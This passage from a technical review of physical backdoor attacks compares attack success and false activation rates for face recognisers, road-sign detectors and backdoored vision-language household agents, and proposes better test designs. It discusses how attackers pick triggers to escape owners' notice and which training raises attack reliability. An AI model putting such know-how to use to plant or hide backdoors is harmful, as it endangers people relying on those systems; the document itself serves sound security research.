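The trigger in *CIS-BA* is an arrangement of a person and an umbrella, so *CIS-BA* also tested arrangements just outside the trigger's definition, using about 3,200 frames from three real videos. The false activation rate, averaged over the videos, was between 0.47% and 3.92%, depending on the detector and the attack's goal. The highest rate for a single video was 10.99%, in the video where the attack also failed most often. Both the failures and the false activations occurred close to the limits of the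 definition, so the averages depend heavily on how many borderline frames the videos contained.

### What an owner might notice

Wenger and colleagues point out that false activations could make a model's owner suspicious during training or validation, before the attacker has used the trigger. This depends on what the owner's test photographs contain. If five of them show people in headbands, and each has an independent 50% chance of activating the backdoor, the chance of at least one false activation is 97%. At the 0.7% rate for sunglasses in the study by Dao and colleagues, the owner would need about 100 photographs of similar objects for a 50% chance of seeing a false activation.

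An owner who sees a wrong answer may not suspect a backdoor, because face recognisers also make mistakes when a hat or mask hides part of the face. False activations all produce the same name, while ordinary mistakes are more likely to be spread over several. An owner who counts wrong answers by label could notice this pattern, though a model with no backdoor can show a similar one if a person it recognises often wears eyeglasses.

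Accidental activation complicates the attacker's choice of trigger. Wenger and colleagues conclude that the trigger should be distinctive enough to avoid false activations but ordinary enough not to attract attention.

Undetected false activations can also do harm once the model is in use, even if the attacker never returns. A face recogniser could admit a stranger under the target's name, or a detector could miss a pedestrian whose shirt resembles the trigger. *BadVLA* (2025) warns that everyday objects could trigger backdoors in robots without anyone realising. It shows that a backdoor can respond to real objects such as a red mug, but not how often an unintended object would activate it.

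### Whether robustness costs precision

Under some physical conditions, no training method can make a backdoor both robust and precise. Let $P$ be the distribution of images the model receives when the trigger is present, and $Q$ the distribution when a similar object takes its place. For any model,

$$\big|\text{ASR} - \text{FAR}\big| \;\le\; \text{TV}(P, Q),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. At long range, two different logos may shrink to the same few blurred pixels. If their images have become indistinguishable, a backdoor that responds to one logo 90% of the time must also respond to the other 90% of the time.

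Nearby objects in good light usually produce distinguishable images, so the limit allows both a high ASR and a low false activation rate. In *BEAT*, Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025) show that training can improve both. They studied simulated household agents that abandon their task when they see a knife or a vase. They first trained the agents on ordinary scenes and on scenes showing the trigger in many places and from many viewpoints. Then they used pairs of scenes that differed only in whether the trigger was present to train the agents to prefer the right action in each.

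| Model and simulator | Activation without the trigger, before → after paired training | ASR, before → after paired training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, OmniGibson | 7.0% → 0.0% | 47.6% → 77.9% |
| Qwen2-VL, ALFRED | 22.5% → 0.0% | 40.2% → 59.2% |
| InternVL3, OmniGibson | 50.0% → 0.0% | 46.5% → 74.1% |
| InternVL3, ALFRED | 81.3% → 0.0% | 69.0% → 80.8% |

Varied views of the trigger were not enough to make these backdoors precise. But Zhan and colleagues counted activations in scenes without the trigger, and those scenes may not have contained anything resembling it. An agent with no activations in such scenes could still respond to a similar object, such as a spatula when the trigger is a knife.

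The expected trade-off between augmentation and precision is an inference, because no published study appears to have trained the same backdoor with and without physical-transformation augmentation and compared its response to similar objects. Li and colleagues measured how random transformations of the poisoned images affect the ASR, but not whether the transformations make similar patterns more likely to activate the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues used augmentation for all their models, so they had no unaugmented model against which to compare their high false activation rates. Ma and colleagues raised one detector's average ASR from 85.88% to 97.88% by adding 50 images for poor light and long range, but they did not report tests of the other shirts before and after that change.

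The size of any trade-off probably depends on which changes the attacker simulates. Moving a bandana around the picture does not make it look more like a hat. Varying a trigger's colour could be riskier, especially for the blue shirt, which differs from the other shirts only in colour. A direct test would be to train one model with each kind of augmentation and one with none, then run them all on photographs of the trigger and similar objects taken at the same distances and in the same light.

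## Success rates of photographed and digitally stamped triggers

Published attack success rates (ASRs) for photographed triggers range from 0% to 100%. Studies use different triggers and conditions, and they also train and test their models differently. The best way to separate these causes is to test the same backdoored model with both a stamped trigger and a real one, which few studies have done. Two studies of face recognition found little difference between the triggers, while tests on object detectors usually found a clearly lower ASR with the real one.

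### Real objects on real faces

Wenger and colleagues used photographs of people wearing the trigger for both training and testing. The table gives their results at a poisoning rate of 25%, averaged over ten target people. Each cell shows the ASR followed by clean accuracy, both in per cent.

| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100 / 98 | 98 / 90 | 96 / 90 |
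| Sunglasses | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 94 / 99 |
| Tattoo, outline | 99 / 99 | 99 / 90 | 95 / 92 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99 / 99 | 99 / 90 | 95 / 93 |
| White tape | 98 / 98 | 95 / 97 | 81 / 94 |
| Bandana | 98 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 98 / 94 |
| Earrings | 69 / 92 | 58 / 89 | 85 / 63 |

Wenger and colleagues say that every trigger except the earrings had an attack success rate above 90%, but the white tape on DenseNet is another exception. Some triggers noticeably reduced clean accuracy. Models without a backdoor labelled 99% to 100% of clean photographs correctly, so an owner might well investigate a model that scored 90%.

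Some of these successes may be images of the target person that were labeled correctly, since models without a backdoor classified 10% of images as the target. If so, the 69% success rate for earrings on VGG16 drops to about 66% when only the other nine people are counted. Rates near 100% would barely change.

The experiment with 65 added public figures avoids this problem, because the target was a public figure and only the ten volunteers wore the trigger. On VGG16, the ASR was 97% to 100% for the sunglasses, bandana and tattoos, but 85% for the dots and 68% for the white tape. The ASR for the sunglasses and bandana also stayed above 95% in tests with up to 500 people, according to the supplement to the conference paper.

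A smaller test on everyday objects used a yellow smiley sticker as the trigger and reached an ASR of about 90% at poisoning rates of 5% to 10%. This result is harder to interpret because the clean pictures came from ImageNet, a public collection, while the researchers photographed the objects with stickers in their own surroundings. The model could have learned to recognise those surroundings, or the camera, instead of the sticker. Testing the model on photographs of the same objects without stickers would have checked this.

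### Why the earrings performed poorly

The tattoos were about as small as the earrings but worked much better, so Wenger and colleagues suspected that the earrings worked poorly because of their position. Class activation maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that contribute most to a model's answer, showed that the earring models relied mainly on the face whether or not the person wore earrings. The researchers then digitally moved the earring around the picture and trained three models for each position. The ASR fell as the earring moved away from the centre of the face.

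They also moved the bandana and sunglasses down to the neck. Each cell again shows the ASR, then clean accuracy.

| Trigger and position | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings, on the face | 99 / 100 | 98 / 85 | 100 / 93 |
| Earrings, off the face | 69 / 91 | 58 / 88 | 86 / 63 |
| Bandana, on the face | 98 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 98 / 94 |
| Bandana, off the face | 72 / 93 | 88 / 66 | 95 / 64 |
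| Sunglasses, on the face | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 95 / 98 |
| Sunglasses, off the face | 81 / 90 | 73 / 78 | 100 / 82 |

On VGG16, the attack success rate was 18 to 30 percentage points lower when the trigger was off the face. Digital editing cannot explain this drop, because the earrings were edited when on the face and the bandana and sunglasses when off it, yet all three worked better on the face.

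DenseNet's results fit the explanation less well. Its attack success rate was higher with the sunglasses at the neck than on the face, and fell by only three points when the bandana was moved off the face. But clean accuracy fell sharply for all three objects. Wenger and colleagues believe that when a model makes little use of an off-face trigger, it instead associates the target's name with facial features in the poisoned photographs, and then gives that name to some people who are not wearing the trigger.

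The same bias can raise the ASR, so DenseNet's high off-face rates may partly reflect a damaged model. Comparing each ASR with the share of clean photographs that the model misidentifies as the target would show how much the bias contributes, but the supplement plots those errors for only five target people.

The trigger's position may also matter less in other recognisers. Because Wenger and colleagues retrained only the last two layers, their models relied on existing face features, which may make little use of the ears. A recogniser trained from scratch might learn an earring trigger more easily, but the study did not test one.

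### From stamped training to real triggers

Wenger and colleagues tested whether pasted objects could replace real ones during training. They photographed the sunglasses and bandana against a blank background and pasted them onto clean pictures of faces. They trained models at poisoning rates from 0% to 40%, then tested them with both pasted and real objects. The attack success rate curves for the two were similar, and both reached high values.

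This is good evidence that a backdoor learned from pasted copies can respond to the real object, though the test conditions were favourable. The copies came from photographs of the objects, so they had realistic colours and some camera effects. Both objects were large, and the people in the test also appeared in the training data.

Pasquini and Böhme made a closer comparison, using webcam pictures of the same eight volunteers with printed and digitally stamped copies of their square in matching positions. The attack success rates were similar, but the model's confidence was generally lower with the printed copies.

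Printing and the webcam could have weakened the trigger even though the ASRs were similar. The model had not learned to identify the volunteers, and on pictures of other people it had not learned to identify, the stamped trigger had worked almost every time in its normal position. A trigger that reliable can lose some of its effect before the model's answer changes. The printed card was also fully opaque, while the stamped trigger had 70% opacity, and the higher opacity may have made up for some of the loss. With only eight volunteers, one changed answer moves the ASR in any one position by 12.5 percentage points.

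Lower confidence matters if a system rejects uncertain answers. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the target a probability above 85%. Under that rule, a printed trigger could fail where a stamped one succeeds, even if the model names the same person in both cases.

The researchers' results with real glasses were mixed. They trained a face recogniser on pictures of 1,283 people from YouTube videos. They then photographed five friends from five angles, first in black sunglasses and again in red-framed reading glasses. To test one friend, they trained on the 20 photographs of the other four in the same glasses, plus up to 180 pictures with the glasses faintly blended in by software. The attack needed both kinds of picture to work.

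With the sunglasses, the ASR for two of the friends was 100% after 40 poisoned pictures. For the other three, it stayed below 100% even with 200. The reading glasses worked less well, though the ASR was at least 20% for everyone after 80 poisoned pictures. Each person's rate comes from five photographs, so 20% means one photograph worked. Chen, Liu and colleagues consider one working angle per person a severe threat. That is reasonable if an attacker can try several poses, but less so if they have only one chance.

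Two differences may explain why these results were less consistent than those of Wenger and colleagues. The person in the test never appeared in the training data, and the poisoning rate was far lower. Each training pass used 115,470 pictures, 90 of each person, so the rate would have been only about 0.08% even if every picture labeled with the target's name had been poisoned.

*Just Rotate it* (2022) studies a backdoor that is triggered by rotating a traffic sign, without adding any object. The researchers trained classifiers on digitally rotated pictures, then took 30 photographs of a real stop sign at each of several angles. The results were similar to the digital ones except at 15°, where the attack success rate fell by about 15% to 40%. The researchers suspect that outdoor conditions interfere with small rotations. A slightly crooked camera could also make a sign turned by 15° look nearly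 upright.

### Detectors and real road signs

Backdoor attacks have been less successful in tests on object detectors. In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested several detectors on videos from moving cars and drones. They put real triggers on eight kinds of road sign to make the detectors report a 110 km/h speed limit, and also tried to make them identify a car as a motorcycle. They concluded that training with stamped triggers works against classifiers but does not produce effective attacks on detectors in the real world. Their own method, Morphing, was much more successful.

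Dunnett and colleagues later tested several methods on the real signs from that study, using a blue square as the trigger. For attacks meant to change a sign's label, the table compares BadDet, an earlier method that only poisons the training data, with their own method, which also changes the training loss. The figures are percentages averaged over three trigger arrangements. The "true sign" columns show how often the detector still output the correct label in the photographs.

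| Detector | BadDet ASR, stamped → photographed | BadDet, true sign | New method ASR, stamped → photographed | New method, true sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.25 → 79.79 | 81.24 | 96.41 → 85.16 | 44.41 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.74 → 94.06 | 99.01 | 97.77 → 89.80 | 26.79 |
| DINO | 94.05 → 79.83 | 22.18 | 95.74 → 81.54 | 18.53 |
| YOLOv5 | 96.57 → 82.08 | 21.77 | 91.97 → 67.66 | 30.90 |

With BadDet, Faster R-CNN nearly always reported both the false sign and the true one for the same object. This ASR counts a success whenever the target label is reported, even alongside the true label, so judged by ASR alone, BadDet appears to have carried over well to photographs. Whether the two labels would make a car respond to the false sign depends on how its software handles conflicting labels.

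BadDet was more effective on DINO and YOLOv5. Subtracting the "true sign" rate from the ASR shows that the false label replaced the true one in at least 58% and 60% of cases, respectively. Training with digitally stamped triggers can therefore work on real signs with some detectors, so Doan and colleagues' conclusion looks too general.

Making real signs disappear was harder. The new method's ASR was 92.95% to 97.75% with stamped triggers but 59.59% to 85.16% in photographs. The method from *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) had an ASR of 0.53% to 38.05% in photographs. For its physical attack, the 2022 paper had given example iPhone pictures with detections from another detector, Sparse R-CNN, but no success rate.

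Photography only partly explains that method's low rates. On Faster R-CNN, its ASR was 4.04% even with stamped triggers, so the backdoor barely worked before photography was involved. On FCOS, the ASR fell from 61.91% with stamped triggers to 15.37% with photographed ones, which is a clearer sign of a problem with the photographs.

The stamped and photographed tests also used different sets of signs. When Dunnett and colleagues tested Morphing on attacks that change a sign's label, its ASR was higher in photographs than with stamped triggers on all four detectors. On FCOS, it rose from 59.98% to 76.71%. The real signs may have been easier in some respects, or Morphing may have benefited from using images of real triggers in training.

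### Reported rates side by side

The table groups results by the kind of trigger used in training and in testing. A dash means the row has no comparable stamped test. The results from Xue and colleagues are for their "complex" scene, without augmentation.

| Study and task | Trigger | Trigger in training | Poisoning rate | Capture conditions and test images | ASR, stamped test | ASR, photographed test |
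|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and colleagues, faces | Sunglasses | Photographed | 25% | Clear portraits; roughly 240, estimated from the size of the collection | – | 94–100% |
| Wenger and colleagues, faces | Earrings | Photographed | 25% | As above | – | 58–85% |
| Xue and colleagues, faces | Black square on forehead | Photographed | 0.5% | Difficult conditions; 20 | – | 5% |
| Chen, Liu and colleagues, faces | Two pairs of glasses | Photographed and stamped | At most about 0.08% | Five angles; 5 per person and pair | – | Up to 100%, varying by person and glasses |
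| Wenger and colleagues, faces | Sunglasses and bandana | Stamped | 0–40% | Photographs of volunteers | High | Similar to stamped |
| Pasquini and Böhme, faces | Printed square | Stamped | Ready-made model | Webcam, varied rooms and light; 8 people in several positions | High in the normal position | Similar to stamped |
| Wu and colleagues, traffic signs | Fluorescent mark | Stamped | 5% | 1–4 m, day and night; apparently about 10 per position | About 97% | 50–100% where visible |
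| Dunnett and colleagues, changing a sign's label | Blue square | Stamped | 50% | Real road signs from Doan and colleagues | 92–98% | 68–90% |
| Dunnett and colleagues, hiding a sign | Blue square | Stamped | 50% | As above | 93–98% | 60–85% |

None of these rows covers the fourth combination, a model trained only on photographed triggers and tested with stamped ones. That test matters less for a physical attack, but it could help show whether the model had learned the trigger or something else in the photographs.

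Other recent results are just as varied. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* reports an attack success rate of 57% for traffic cones, while *CIS-BA* reports more than 90% for an umbrella trigger.

### Why similar percentages can mean different things

Wenger and colleagues randomly split each trigger's photographs between training and testing, so nearly identical pictures of the same person can appear in both. Chen, Liu and colleagues set a harder test by leaving the person they tested out of training. The video test by Wenger and colleagues used new places and a different phone but the same volunteers, so its 95% ASR was not measured on people absent from training.

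Studies also define success differently. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* measured its digital attack by the drop in average precision, which also falls when a detector outputs extra or badly placed boxes. When Dunnett and colleagues tested the attack on everyday photographs, FCOS missed only 28.65% of the objects in pictures with the trigger, although its average precision of 4.89% suggested near-total failure.

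Success in video can be counted per frame or per encounter, and a rate per frame cannot show how often an attack would achieve its purpose. If frames are independent, a trigger that works in 20% of them has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten frames, which may be enough to open a door. Under the same assumption, a trigger that works in 90% of frames has only a 4% chance of hiding someone in all of 30 frames. In real video, neighbouring frames tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the first probability and raises the second.

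Researchers can also raise a reported rate by leaving out difficult conditions. Wu and colleagues gave no daytime rate for their fluorescent trigger at 3 m or 4 m, because the pattern was not clearly visible. The ASR averages 95% across the ten daytime positions with a rate. Counting the other ten as failures lowers the average to 47.5%. This lower figure is closer to the attack's reliability by day, since the 95% describes only how well the model responds to a visible mark.

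Reporting only the best result has a similar effect. *Physical Backdoor* (Yin et al., 2024) reports ASRs of "up to" 98.21% in digital tests and 98.38% with a real thermal camera. Readers cannot tell from these two maxima whether the camera typically made a difference. Chance can also inflate a maximum. If a backdoor had a true ASR of 90% in each of 20 settings, and researchers took 50 independent photographs in each, the highest measured ASR would be 96% or more about nine times in ten.

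### How much 20 photographs can show

Suppose a trigger works in 18 of 20 independent photographs. The measured ASR is 90%, but the true rate could be quite different. A Wilson interval estimates the range of true rates compatible with the result. For a measured rate $\hat p$ from $n$ photographs, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

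where $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.9$ and $n = 20$, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The simpler formula $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ would give an impossible upper limit of 103%.

In the sunglasses test by Chen, Liu and colleagues, the trigger worked in all five photographs of some people, which gives a confidence interval of 57% to 100% for the success rate. One success out of five gives 4% to 62%. These intervals overlap, so even a difference between 20% and 100% is uncertain with so few photographs. The calculation also assumes that the photographs are independent, but each set of five shows the same person in the same glasses.

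Frames from one video are a more extreme case. If each video has $k$ frames and the correlation between the results of two frames from the same video is $\rho$, then $n$ frames carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent pictures. The 19 T-shirt videos by Ma and colleagues have about 11,800 frames, or some 620 per video. With a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth only about 38 independent pictures, and with a correlation of 0.1, about 190. The actual correlation is unknown, but the number of frames greatly overstates the precision of the results.

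Repeated publication can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) states that backdoors have consistently proved resilient in real conditions. But the about 11,800 frames it describes, with clothing as the trigger, appear to come from the videos in the 2022 study by Ma and colleagues, so the results should not count as independent confirmation.

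### A more informative test

A better test would start with a standard setting, such as a trigger facing the camera at 2 m in even light. Researchers would then change distance, angle and light one at a time, using the same backdoored model throughout. Testing four distances, three angles and three kinds of light this way would take only eight settings, because all three series include the standard one.

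Researchers would also need to test these changes together. Suppose the ASR is 95% in the standard setting and 80% when the trigger is either farther away or turned. If the losses added up, the ASR would be 65% with both changes. But it could be 20%, because each change reduces the number of pixels on the trigger. Testing every combination of the distances, angles and lights above would take 36 settings, so they might choose a smaller set that includes the conditions they expect in use.

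In each setting, four pictures of the same scene would answer most of the questions that a single ASR leaves open:

| Picture | What it measures |
|---|---|
| With the real trigger | ASR for the photographed trigger |
| Without the trigger | Clean accuracy, and how often the model gives the target class anyway |
| Without the trigger, with a digital copy stamped in the same place | ASR for the stamped trigger under the same conditions |
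| With a similar object instead of the trigger | False activation rate |

The stamped copy should have the same size, angle and opacity as the real trigger. A large gap between the two attack success rates would then suggest that printing, lighting or the camera had altered the trigger's appearance. If both rates were low, the model probably could not recognise the trigger at that size or angle, even without those changes. Running the same pictures through a model with no backdoor would show which errors the poor conditions cause by themselves.

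Twenty photographs per setting would reveal a collapse in attack success rate (ASR) but could easily miss a moderate drop. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in ASR from 90% to 75%, researchers would need about 100 independent photographs in each setting. Photographing the same scenes in both settings could reduce that number. For a result that applies beyond one room and one group of volunteers, the photographs should also include people, places and cameras absent from the training data.
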